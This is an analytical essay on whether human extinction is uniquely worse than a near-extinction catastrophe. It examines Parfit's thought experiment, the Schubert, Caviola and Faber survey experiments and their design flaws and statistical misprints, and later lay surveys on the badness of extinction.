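# Is human extinction uniquely bad? What the public, philosophers and AI risk researchers judge

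## Three outcomes and two differences: the question being asked

Human extinction is the death of all humans. Most people think it would be bad. A harder question is how much worse it would be than a near-extinction catastrophe, which kills most people but leaves enough alive for humanity to recover. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time, usually answer that extinction would be far worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Someone who looks mainly at the deaths will see a much smaller difference between the two. A related question is how extinction compares with futures in which people survive but can never again decide their collective future, for example under a permanent world dictatorship or an AI system that nobody can remove.

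The question is whether human extinction would be bad in some way beyond the very large number of deaths it involves. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Their deaths differ from extinction in that other people outlive them, and the dispute is about how much that matters.

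### Parfit's comparison

The thought experiment behind most of this discussion comes from the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He took it for granted that peace is best and the war with no survivors is worst, and asked whether the difference between peace and 99% dead is greater than the difference between 99% and 100% dead. He thought most people would say the first difference is greater, but he believed the second was "very much greater".

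If one goes by deaths, the majority view looks obvious. In a world of 8 billion people the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and going on to 100% adds another 80 million. Whatever makes the last step so large for Parfit, it can't be the extra bodies. His reason was time. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so everything that has happened so far may be a tiny fraction of civilized history. If that whole possible history were a day, he wrote, the part behind us would be a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion come to about 0.4 seconds.)

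Parfit thought the billion years ahead would lead two very different groups to share his view. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that destroying mankind would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes", because of all the happiness it would prevent. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world-wide community. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds still lie in future centuries.

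Straight after the comparison, Parfit points to the length of the future, a fact that a reader with no interest in moral philosophy can accept. The philosopher Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, instead takes Parfit's main reason to be the hope of progress in ethics. The passage does come from a section on the future of moral philosophy, and Parfit did think that non-religious ethics had the most progress still to make.

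### Turning it into a question for the public

Parfit's remark about "most people" was a guess. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested it in an experiment and found that most laypeople answered as he had predicted. They kept his structure but changed the wording. They wrote "no catastrophe" where Parfit had "peace", because peace has pleasant associations that might sway the answer. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

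They call the gap between no catastrophe and near-extinction *the first difference*, and the gap between near-extinction and extinction *the second difference*. A respondent finds extinction *uniquely bad* if she judges the second difference greater than the first.

This test is stricter than the phrase "uniquely bad" suggests. Suppose someone scores no catastrophe at 0, the death of 80% at −100 and extinction at −190. She thinks extinction is nearly twice as bad as a disaster that kills more than six billion people. But her first difference is 100 and her second is only 90, so she counts as denying that extinction is uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues also describe the idea more loosely, as the view that extinction is much worse than catastrophes that kill nearly everyone, and by that standard she might well count as accepting it. Readers of the results can easily confuse the two meanings.

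So people can disagree with Parfit and still think extinction is the worst of the three outcomes. He and the majority he had in mind rank the outcomes in the same order but disagree about the relative sizes of the differences between them. Some people reject the order itself. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions the view that an early end to humanity would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species. People who hold that view are not part of this dispute, and the experimenters asked about the differences only when respondents had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

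Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. So an *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Greaves explains why a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. In one of her examples, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns. In another, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the whole world. People go on living in both cases, but most of what the future could have held is gone.

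A near-extinction catastrophe therefore may or may not be an existential one, because enough people survive for recovery to be possible but not certain. Respondents who are told only that 80% of the world's population dies have to make their own assumptions about what happens next, and their answer can depend heavily on those assumptions.

### When the second difference is greater

A little algebra makes the dependence exact. Let L be the value of the remaining lives of the people alive now, F the value of the whole later future, and r the share of F that one expects to survive the near-extinction catastrophe. (If recovery is all or nothing, r is just the probability of recovery.) Now write down the value that each outcome leaves in place:

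- no catastrophe: L + F
- 80% die: 0.2L + rF
- everyone dies: 0

Subtracting each line from the one above it gives

- first difference = 0.8L + (1 − r)F
- second difference = 0.2L + rF

The second difference is greater only if 0.2L + rF > 0.8L + (1 − r)F, which rearranges to

**(2r − 1)F > 0.6L**

The right-hand side is the head start that the first difference gets from the deaths, four-fifths of humanity against one-fifth. The left-hand side is what the future has to contribute to overcome it. Setting L = 1 measures the future in units of present people's remaining lives:

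| F | r | First difference | Second difference | Which is greater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.65 | first |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 9.2 | second |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | first |
| 10 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 2.2 | first |

When r is 0.9, the verdict changes once F exceeds 0.75. A person who is fairly confident of recovery will therefore side with Parfit if she values the later future more than three-quarters as much as the lives of people alive today, even if that future is much shorter than a billion years.

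If r is 0.5 or less, the left-hand side is zero or negative for any non-negative F, so the second difference is never greater, however large F is. At F = 1,000 and r = 0.5, the two differences are 500.8 and 500.2, and the first is still larger because it includes more of the deaths. When the near-extinction catastrophe already removes half or more of the expected future, at most half remains to be lost through extinction.

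Parfit made the stronger claim that the second difference is "very much greater". Even if the future is immense, that requires recovery to be close to certain. As F grows, the ratio of the second difference to the first approaches r/(1 − r), which is 9 to 1 when r is 0.9 and 99 to 1 when r is 0.99, but only 1.5 to 1 when r is 0.6.

For Parfit's original 99%, the same steps give (2r − 1)F > 0.98L. If r is 0.9, F must exceed about 1.2L instead of 0.75L. Presumably r is also lower, since 80 million survivors have worse prospects than 1.6 billion. For both reasons, the experimenters' switch to 80% makes it easier to find extinction uniquely bad, so it can't explain why most people don't.

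This additive model is a simplification and isn't meant to describe how respondents think. It counts a death as the loss of the person's remaining years and leaves out the terror and grief. It also has no term for how bad humanity's ending is in itself, apart from any happiness or achievement it prevents. Someone who cares about that would add a fixed amount to the second difference and might find extinction uniquely bad even if F were zero.

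### Why someone might deny it

In the model, a person may deny that extinction is uniquely bad because she gives the future little weight, expects it to be short or poor, or doubts that humanity would recover. Any one of these reasons can be enough.

F is the value of the future according to the person judging, who may give little weight to unborn people. Greaves notes that the enormous badness of early extinction follows naturally from totalism, the view that the welfare of everyone who ever lives adds up. It is much less clear what follows from "person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to its being bad for somebody, since people who never exist can't lose anything. If F is zero, the first difference is 0.8 and the second is 0.2, the same ratio as the deaths.

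A person can also give future people full weight but expect little from the future, though this takes a bleak forecast. Suppose that people alive today have forty years left on average, and that population and quality of life stay as they are for Parfit's billion years. F is then about 25 million times L. To lower F to 0.75 times L by shortening the future alone, she would have to expect humanity to last only about thirty years beyond the lives of people now living. F can also be low because future lives are bad. *Would extinction be so bad?* (Crisp, 2021) treats the value of continued existence as an open question, given the amount of suffering on Earth. A person who thinks later lives will be barely worth living may put F close to zero even if she expects many of them. If she thinks they will be worse than nothing, F is negative, and she may no longer rank extinction last.

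Doubt about recovery is the reason that Parfit's passage does least to address. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, grant for the sake of argument that good lives add value whenever people live them, and then question the assumption that population bounces back. They consider catastrophes that kill people but leave land and machines intact, and compare three models of how many children people have:

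- In the Malthusian model natural resources limit the population. Each survivor has more to live on, and numbers climb back.
- In a model where social norms fix the size of families, a smaller population has no particular reason to catch up.
- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, parents respond to wages and wealth. The loss can be permanent, and can even end up proportionally larger than the original shock.

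A catastrophe that destroys people and all other productive resources in the same proportion leaves the survivors' economic situation roughly as it was. They have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the population stays proportionally lower permanently. If value is proportional to the number of lives, r is near 0.2 for an 80% catastrophe of this kind, as in the last row of the table. The first difference is then four times the second for any positive F, because present and future value both shrink by four-fifths.

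This conclusion relies heavily on models of fertility. For r to stay at 0.2, the same behaviour would have to persist for as long as the future lasts, and almost anything about family life could change in that time. Alexandrie and Eden attach a similar proviso to their own boldest estimates. Their argument does show that a value of r near 1 needs defending, but it has more force against the utilitarians than against the other group Parfit describes. To a utilitarian, a humanity that stays at a fifth of its size has lost four-fifths of its future. Someone who cares about the highest achievements in science and art may think that 1.6 billion people could reach most of them, so for her r might still be close to 1.

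In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) thought it mattered in practice why people judge the first difference to be greater. He suspected that many of them are pessimistic about the long-term future. He saw this as good news because information might change such a belief, whereas a deep conviction that extinction isn't that important would be harder to change. This assumes that the pessimists are mistaken, and he acknowledged that not everyone would agree. A respondent who says only that the first difference is greater could hold either view.

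## What laypeople answer when asked without prompting

Philosophers often cited Parfit's guess about what most people think, but according to Schubert and colleagues, nobody had tested it before their study. They asked members of the British and American public and students at the University of Oxford, and randomly assigned people within each group to one of several versions of the question. The control version, given to 257 Britons, 164 Americans and 99 students, included no comment on what the outcomes would mean for humanity's future, so it shows how people answer without prompting.

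### The two questions

Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst. Outcome A was "There is no catastrophe." Outcome B was "There is a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population." Outcome C was worded the same as B, but with 100% instead of 80%.

Only participants who ranked A best and C worst were asked the follow-up question. A second page showed them the outcomes again. Schubert and colleagues said they were now interested in how far apart the outcomes were, and asked, "In terms of badness, which difference is greater?" The options were the difference between A and B (the first difference) and the difference between B and C (the second).

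Like the switch to 80%, replacing Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" makes his own answer easier to give, because peace would be an improvement on the present world and would widen the first difference. Leaving out nuclear war could make his answer easier or harder to give. Schubert explained that the team had no special interest in nuclear war. But without a named cause, each participant has to imagine one, and a war that ruins farmland leaves survivors with worse prospects than a disease that leaves the farms intact.

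The experimenters also made two smaller changes that they don't discuss. Parfit's middle outcome was a war that kills 99% of the world's "existing" population. They dropped "existing", which might have reminded readers that other people could exist later, and added "immediately", which emphasizes the moment of death. The control version also doesn't use the word "extinct". Participants had to infer that if 100% of people die, there will never be any more, which is easy to work out but unnecessary for comparing death tolls.

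### The answers

| Sample | Ranked the outcomes | Gave the expected ranking | Chose the second difference | Share of those with the expected ranking | Share of everyone in the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 257 | 213 | 50 | 23.5% | 19.5% |
| American public | 164 | 144 | 27 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| Oxford students | 99 | 65 | 24 | 36.9% | 24.2% |

Parfit was right about the majority in all three samples. Sampling error alone doesn't undermine this result. The 95% confidence intervals for the shares in the fifth column run from about 18% to 30% for the Britons, 13% to 26% for the Americans and 26% to 49% for the small student sample. Schubert and colleagues also preregistered the British and American studies, which limited their ability to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

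All 321 people who chose the first difference had just ranked extinction as the worst of the three outcomes, so the majority aren't indifferent to it.

### The people who never got the second question

The published percentages leave out everyone who gave an unexpected ranking: 44 Britons (17%), 20 Americans (12%) and 34 Oxford students (34%). When asked about this group at his talk, Schubert put it at about 10% and advised against drawing much from it, because online surveys always bring in some answers that are difficult to understand. That explanation may be adequate for the Americans, but it is much less convincing for a third of the students.

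There are six ways to rank three outcomes, and five of them led to exclusion. In four of those five, extinction (C) isn't the worst outcome. A participant might put C first because she thinks other species would be better off without humans, or put B last because she imagines the survivors' lives as so bad that extinction would be kinder. These participants clearly don't find extinction uniquely bad, and it is reasonable to count them that way.

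The fifth order differs in putting the death of 80% first, no catastrophe second and extinction last. Someone who believes the planet is badly overcrowded could give this ranking. She would see the change from A to B as an improvement and the change from B to C as a disaster, so she would find extinction uniquely bad in Parfit's sense, but the ranking step would still exclude her. The article gives only the total number of unexpected rankings, not the number for each order.

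The last column of the table counts all of these people as not finding extinction uniquely bad. If all of them had instead chosen the second difference, the shares would rise to 37% of the Britons, 29% of the Americans and 59% of the students. Including them therefore couldn't produce a majority in either sample of the general public. It could among the students, but only if at least 26 of the 34 preferred the death of 80% of humanity to no catastrophe while still ranking extinction last, which seems very unlikely.

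Carelessness is one possible reason so many students gave unexpected rankings. A participant who mistakenly listed the outcomes from worst to best was excluded, whatever she believed. In the two public samples, the experimenters first removed people who failed an attention check, but for the students they mention removing only eight who gave no answer. More careless participants may therefore have remained among the students.

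Carelessness can't easily explain the whole third. Another 97 Oxford students, assigned at random, read a version in which humanity goes on to a wonderful future unless it dies out, and only 15 of them (15%) gave an unexpected ranking. Careless students should be about equally common in both groups, and a gap as large as the one between 34% and 15% would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand times. Perhaps the longer text made people read more closely. More likely, a fair number of students in the control group meant what they answered, and had doubts about the world as it is that the promise of a better one would have removed.

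The usual percentages count only participants who remained after the ranking step. By that measure, 36.9% of Oxford students agreed with Parfit, compared with 23.5% of the British public. As shares of everyone in the condition, the figures are 24.2% and 19.5%. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the two populations may not really differ. The gap is wider in the usual percentages because the ranking step removed twice as large a proportion of the students, which made the remaining 65 a more select group than the 213 Britons.

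### What a forced choice can't tell

In the second question, people can say which difference is greater but not by how much. Someone who thinks the first difference is slightly greater gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a hundred times greater, and someone who thinks the two are equal cannot say so.

This matters when judging how much the public as a whole cares about the last step. Suppose 77 of every 100 people would score the first difference at 55 and the second at 45, while the other 23 would score them at 10 and 90. A forced choice would then produce roughly the British result, but the average scores would be about 45 for the first difference and 55 for the second, in line with Parfit's view. The British data don't rule out this pattern or the opposite one, in which the majority feel strongly and the minority barely lean the other way.

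The question's format doesn't seem to be the main reason most participants chose the first difference. Participants in a hurry could subtract the figures they see, 80% and 100%, and compare gaps of 80 and 20 without thinking about either catastrophe. They could also pick the first answer listed, which in the published wording is the difference between A and B. But if either habit were dominant, most people would choose the first difference whenever they saw the same figures and answers. Instead, most participants chose the second difference when the text promised a very good future, and most people who work on existential risk chose it even in the control version. Random answers don't explain the result either, because they push the share choosing the second difference towards 50%. If a tenth of the 213 Britons had been guessing, the share among the rest would be about 21%, slightly lower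 than the published figure.

A stronger objection is that the experimenters don't report asking whether people expected humanity to recover from outcome B. Schubert accepted that some participants may believe it wouldn't. Such a participant could share all of Parfit's values and disagree with him only about what 1.6 billion survivors could rebuild, yet her answer in the control group would look the same as that of someone who gives no weight to future people.

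Pessimism about the future is a less promising explanation, at least by itself. In one preliminary study that Schubert described, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, while in the published Study 1 the average answer was slightly better than the present. Neither expectation is nearly bleak enough. By the earlier arithmetic, a few decades of such a future beyond present lifetimes would make the second difference greater for anyone who counts future lives fully and is fairly confident of recovery. Participants who chose the first difference must therefore have doubted recovery, given future lives much less weight, or not thought about the future when they answered. Responses to the control version can't distinguish between these explanations.

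### Whose opinion it is

Neither public sample was drawn at random from a national population. The Britons came from Prolific, a website where people complete studies for payment, and Schubert said the team usually finds its American participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar marketplace. Only 35% of the British participants were women, and the average age was 37. The 23.5% figure could therefore differ from British opinion as a whole by more than a few points.

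However, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to reverse the majority. Suppose Prolific misses part of the British population entirely, and everyone in that part finds extinction uniquely bad. That part would have to be more than a third of the country for half the population to hold that view.

I'd expect the speed of the answers to matter more than who gave them.

Most participants had probably never considered the question before, and they answered it in a short online survey. Schubert and colleagues caution that the answers don't necessarily reflect people's well-considered views. In their summary of the work, they call lay opinion on the subject relatively unstable, partly because the question is difficult and partly because people have thought about it so little.

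The control version measures quick, unprompted answers, which is what a campaigner needs to know how an audience will react on first hearing that extinction is uniquely bad. It is a poor guide for a government that wants to act on its citizens' values, because that government would need to know what they think after some reflection.

### Replications

The American and student studies replicate the British one, and Schubert and colleagues mention five supplementary studies that further support the findings. All of this work comes from one team. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the three-outcome question, and no one seems to have published a version with a different death toll in the middle outcome.

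Parfit's prediction about a war that kills 99% has therefore not been tested directly. By the earlier algebra, even fewer people should choose the second difference in that case. But a step from 99% to 100% might also make people wonder what the last 1% changes, and so think about the future.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the closest thing to a test outside Britain and America. Caviola was also an author of the earlier experiments. Participants weren't asked to compare extinction with a near-extinction catastrophe, so their answers don't bear on which difference is greater. Coleman and colleagues recommend that later research make this comparison.

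Another comparison suggests that laypeople may care about humanity's survival in a way that the three-outcome question doesn't bring out. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, an undated poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, describes a choice between two histories. In one, a million people are alive at a time for 300,000 years. In the other, a billion are alive at a time for 300 years. People preferred the longer history, although the total number of people and the total happiness are the same in both. The abstract doesn't give the size of the majority, so it is hard to judge how strong the preference is. Neither history involves a catastrophe with victims, whereas in the three-outcome question a participant with the same preference has to weigh it against the deaths, and the first difference contains 4.8 billion more deaths than the second.

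## What makes more people see extinction as uniquely bad

Schubert and colleagues considered two explanations for the majority's answer. People may feel so strongly for the victims that they judge the outcomes by the number of deaths, or they may not think about the long-term future. To test these explanations, the researchers randomly assigned other participants to one of four altered versions of the three-outcome question. Two versions made the deaths less important by replacing humans with zebras or death with sterility. The other two drew attention to the future with a short reminder or the promise of a utopia.

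| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5% (50 of 213) | 18.8% (27 of 144) | 36.9% (24 of 65) |
| Zebras | 44.3% (98 of 221) | 34.6% (55 of 159) | – |
| Sterilization | 46.6% (97 of 208) | 28.8% (44 of 153) | – |
| Reminder | 50.3% (97 of 193) | 39.5% (58 of 147) | – |
| Utopia | 76.7% (165 of 215) | 66.9% (105 of 157) | 76.8% (63 of 82) |

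The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the outcome with no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. In every sample, this share was higher for each altered version tested than for the control group. Only the utopia version produced a clear majority, while Britons who read the reminder split almost evenly, 97 to 96.

### Zebras and sterility

In the zebra version, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The experimenters expected people to feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying human but still care about the species. They picked zebras because losing them would have little effect on humans, unlike losing pigs or dogs. In Britain, the share choosing the second difference was 21 percentage points higher than in the control group, and in the United States it was 16 points higher.

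Weaker sympathy for the victims is a plausible reason, but zebras also differ from humans in other relevant ways. Conservation campaigns have accustomed people to thinking about animals as species and to seeing extinction as the thing to prevent. It is also easier to believe that a fifth of zebras could breed back to their old numbers than that a fifth of humanity could rebuild civilization, since zebras don't need hospitals or power stations. So the switch to zebras may raise r, the share of the future expected to survive the near-extinction catastrophe, as well as reduce the weight people give to the deaths. Either change would make the second difference seem larger relative to the first.

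Sterilization is a cleaner test because the victims are still human. The catastrophe kills nobody but immediately leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. If it sterilizes everyone, humanity still dies out once everyone now alive has died.

The algebra from the opening section shows how much this ought to change. If sterility did no harm to living people, all three outcomes would leave L, the value of their remaining lives, in place. Only F, the value of the later future, would be at stake:

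- first difference = (1 − r)F
- second difference = rF

The second difference is then greater whenever r is above one half, for any positive F. Sterility does harm people, but if it reduces the value of each victim's remaining life by a tenth and r is 0.9, the second difference is greater once F exceeds 0.075L, compared with 0.75L when the victims die. Anyone who is fairly confident of recovery and gives the future even modest weight should therefore find extinction uniquely bad in this version.

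Most participants still didn't judge extinction to be uniquely bad. In Britain, 53% chose the first difference, down from 77% in the control group, and in the United States 71% did, down from 81%. The British result supports the idea that people focus on the deaths, but that can't be the whole explanation, since most people chose the first difference even when there were no deaths.

Some participants may have counted people made sterile much as they would have counted the dead, because being unable to have children is a serious loss for many people. Others may have doubted that humanity would recover. If sterility struck at random, both partners would still be fertile in only about 4% of existing couples, so the next generation would be very small unless many people found new partners or used donors.

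Sterilization also gives participants a reason unrelated to humanity's future to choose the second difference. If everyone is sterile, the last people will grow old with nobody younger to look after them. A participant who cares only about people now alive could find that terrible, so part of the increase may still reflect concern for living people.

The American increase was small enough to leave doubt about whether sterilization had any effect there. The experimenters report P = 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05, which means that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if sterilization made no difference. The result depends on details of the analysis. The experimenters used Yates's correction, which makes the chi-square test for comparing two proportions more cautious. P is about 0.043 without the correction, and about 0.04 with it if the test counts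 everyone assigned to the two versions instead of only those who gave the expected ranking. The data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points, so they are poor evidence that Americans were indifferent to the change.

Another test could describe the deaths as slow and painful. If sympathy for the victims leads people to judge the first difference greater, more people should do so in this version. When an audience member at Schubert's talk asked about a version that emphasized suffering, he said the team hadn't considered one.

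### A reminder about the future

Participants in the salience condition saw the same outcomes as the control group, then read a short paragraph in which they were asked to remember the long-term consequences for humanity. They were told that humanity could have a long future if it doesn't go extinct, even after a catastrophe that kills many people, because it could still recover, but that there is no future if everyone dies.

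Schubert says this paragraph adds no new information and only highlights inferences that people could have made themselves in the control version. If so, the increases of 27 points in Britain and 21 points in the United States show that many people don't think of the future unless someone mentions it.

But the sentence about recovery may have been new information to anyone who had assumed that civilization would never recover from the death of 80% of people. It describes recovery only as possible, not likely, but that could still change the answer of someone who had ruled it out. The experiment therefore can't distinguish people who hadn't thought about the future from people who had assumed that civilization wouldn't recover.

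The paragraph also suggests which consideration the experimenters think important. They put the words "the long-term consequences" in bold, and they don't ask participants to remember the billions of victims. This may have swayed some participants. It can't explain the zebra and sterilization results, because those versions contain no such instruction. It also didn't persuade everybody, since half the Britons and three-fifths of the Americans who read the paragraph still chose the first difference. But it could easily account for some of the increase, and nobody knows how much.

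A fairer design would remind one group about the future, tell another about the chance of recovery, and remind a third of both the victims and the future. If the third group answered like the control group, that would suggest the original effect came more from emphasizing only the future than from reminding people of something they had overlooked.

### The promise of a utopia

The utopia version changes much more. Without a catastrophe, humanity lives for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime, depression or sadness. If 80% of people die, humanity eventually returns to its original size and goes on to the same future. If everyone dies, no humans will ever live again, and all human knowledge and culture are lost forever.

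About three-quarters of the Britons and Oxford students and two-thirds of the Americans chose the second difference. Schubert called the description of the future "a very strong manipulation" and said it wasn't obvious that quite as many people would find extinction uniquely bad if the future were described less positively.

Schubert and colleagues compare this version with the reminder. Since both draw attention to the future, they take the further increase, 26 points in Britain and 27 in the United States, as evidence that the quality of the future matters to people. It probably does. In their survey of Americans, people who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse. But the increase between the two versions can't be a measure of quality alone:

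- Recovery changes from a possibility to a certainty, and it is a full recovery. That removes the worry, raised by Alexandrie and Eden, that the population might stay small forever.
- The future changes from one that could be long to one that will be very long. Length may matter to people in its own right, since Coleman and colleagues found a preference for a longer human history even when total happiness was the same.
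- Participants read about the loss of all knowledge and culture, which the reminder doesn't mention.

In his talk, Schubert attributed the effect to people's beliefs about recovery as well as the quality of the future, which is a broader interpretation than the one in the published article. It is easier to defend, but it still leaves out culture and the length of the future. To isolate the effect of quality, the experimenters would need to promise two groups a full recovery and an equally long future, but tell one of them that life would be no better than today.

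Even in the utopia version, 23% of the Britons, 33% of the Americans and 23% of the Oxford students chose the first difference. With recovery certain, the condition for choosing the second is roughly F > 0.6L, and F now includes a very long stretch of excellent lives. If these respondents accepted the description, doubts about recovery or a gloomy forecast can't explain their answer. Some presumably didn't accept it, and some weren't paying attention. The rest must give very little weight to people who don't exist yet, or think that no amount of later happiness makes up for billions of deaths. This minority is the closest thing in the data to a measure of how many laypeople reject Parfit's view because of their values rather than their expectations.

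### Cognitive reflection

The experimenters also gave participants Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10. A high score suggests that someone tends to check the first answer that comes to mind.

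People with higher scores were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, in both the British and the American samples. Schubert and colleagues call the link suggestive and ask for more research. They think it could mean that deliberation leads people to find extinction uniquely bad while intuition leads them to the opposite view. Warren (2019), in *We’re not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, treats the link as support for the idea that people come to see extinction as uniquely bad once they think beyond the short term.

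The correlation doesn't show that reflection changes people's answers, because participants weren't assigned either to reflect or to answer on impulse. People who do well on the puzzles may also have more education or more experience with abstract thought experiments, and any such difference could influence their answers.

Another problem is that the reported correlation covers all five versions together. Careful readers are more likely to take in and respond to a paragraph about recovery or a long description of utopia. Participants who answer at random pull the share who see extinction as uniquely bad towards 50%, which lowers it in the utopia group. The overall correlation could therefore be positive even if reflection had no effect on answers to the plain question. The correlation within the control group would be more informative, and an experiment that made some people write down their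 reasons before answering would be better still.

### Errors in the printed statistics

Several statistics in the article don't match the counts printed beside them. The chi-square statistic measures how far two groups differ from what one would expect if they were really alike, so a larger value means stronger evidence of a difference. Most of the printed values agree exactly with the counts when one applies Yates's correction. Three of the British ones don't:

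| British comparison | Printed value | Value from the counts | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras and control | 8.82 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| Sterilization and control | 23.83 | 23.83 | 24.8 |
| Reminder and control | 29.90 | 30.30 | 31.5 |
| Utopia and control | 30.30 | 119.3 | 121.5 |
| Utopia and reminder | 29.90 | 29.90 | 31.0 |

These look like copying mistakes. The value 8.82 is correct for zebras in the American sample. The value printed for utopia belongs to the reminder, and the one printed for the reminder belongs to the comparison between the two. All three British effects are stronger than printed, and the correct value for utopia is about four times the printed one.

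The figures for cognitive reflection contain another mistake. For the British sample, the article gives "Exp(B)" as 0.15 and the odds ratio as 1.6, but both terms refer to the factor by which the odds of finding extinction uniquely bad change with each extra point on the test. A factor of 0.15 would mean that reflective people were much less likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which contradicts the text. Most likely, 0.15 is B itself, the logarithm of the odds ratio, and the ratio should be 1.16 but was printed with a digit missing. The American figures fit this explanation, since a B of 0.21 gives a ratio of 1.23 and the printed ratio is 1.2. The British P-value of 0.01 also fits a ratio of 1.16 much better, because a ratio of 1.6 would normally produce a far smaller P-value in a sample of about a thousand people.

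Suppose a person who solves none of the three puzzles on the original test has a 40% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad. With the corrected odds ratio of 1.16 per puzzle, someone who solves all three has a 51% chance. With the printed British ratio of 1.6, the chance would be 73%. Cognitive reflection therefore seems to have only a modest link with the answer.

None of these mistakes changes the direction of a result. Schubert and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction as of October 2026, and the University of Exeter's record of the final version lists none.

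The ranking step also removed different proportions of people from the different groups. In Britain, it removed 10% of those who read about zebras but 22% of those who read the reminder. The people left in each group may therefore differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented. If we count everyone in each group, the British shares are 19% for the control version, 40% for zebras, 38% for sterilization, 39% for the reminder and 67% for utopia. The American shares, in the same order, are 16%, 32%, 26%, 33% and 60%. All four other versions still have higher shares than the control in both countries, but in Britain the reminder now falls just behind zebras and is barely ahead of sterilization. We can't tell from these numbers whether sympathy for the victims or neglect of the future matters more.

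### Considered views or unstable ones

Schubert and colleagues describe lay opinion as relatively unstable and point out that a "mere reminder" was enough to shift the answers. They note that small changes of wording affect answers throughout psychology and suggest that the effects may be especially large for questions about extinction. But they also raise the possibility that people who reflected more carefully would agree to a greater extent that extinction is uniquely bad.

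Most of the results don't show worrying instability. It isn't inconsistent to compare the deaths one way for humans and another way for zebras, or to care more about losing a utopia than about losing an uncertain future. A sensible person could think these differences between the scenarios relevant, and the utopia results suggest that many people's answers depend on such differences.

Only the reminder version bears directly on how stable people's judgments are, because it leaves the three outcomes unchanged. But each participant read only one version, so the increase is a difference between groups, and the experimenters never saw anyone change their mind. The increase shows that a paragraph can change what people say a minute later. It is unknown whether they would still say it the following week, or after hearing someone defend the opposite view.

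Schubert recalled that someone else had run informal studies that made a longer case for the long-term future, including ethical arguments, and that the effect seemed fairly strong. This is weak evidence of what people would think after careful reflection, since the participants apparently heard only one side. A better test would give people time and good arguments from both sides, then ask them again some weeks later. If most of them settled on the second difference, that would suggest the quick answer in the control version was an oversight, whereas a return to the first would suggest the reminder had only a passing influence.

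Even a lasting change of this kind might not affect what people want governments to do. Coleman and colleagues gave Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighing the probability of a disaster against its size, but the priority they gave to preventing extinction stayed the same. This result doesn't contradict the effect of the reminder, because the training covered how to reason about risk rather than how much the future is worth. But it suggests that judgments about priorities are harder to change than judgments about which difference is greater.

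## How bad people think extinction is, and what priority they give to preventing it

The three-outcome question only compares one disaster with another, so it doesn't measure how bad people think extinction would be or how much they want society to do about it. In surveys that measure these directly, most people call extinction bad. Their answers about how much priority to give preventing it are much less consistent, and in one survey at least a third of participants contradicted themselves.

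### How many people call extinction bad

In Study 1, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 (78%) said it would. Participants also felt strongly that extinction needs to be prevented (an average of 6.01 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that they have a moral obligation to prevent it (5.69).

Coleman and colleagues offered a third answer, "neither good nor bad":

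| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, March 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The extra option probably explains some of the gap between these figures and the earlier 78%, since people without a firm opinion could now choose it. But not everyone who declined to call extinction bad was indifferent to it. The 2024 sample also rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 ("not bad at all") to 7 ("extremely bad"), and 74% answered above the midpoint, so at least 19 people who had not called extinction bad must have rated it 5 or more.

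Coleman and colleagues published their article in February 2026 but finished collecting answers in March 2024, so the figures may not match current opinion. The Chinese sample is also small, and they dropped the 59 of its 202 recruits who failed an attention check.

### Why they call it bad

Coleman and colleagues gave their first American sample a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad and asked how strong each was. People gave the most weight to the loss of all human progress, the failure to uphold a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

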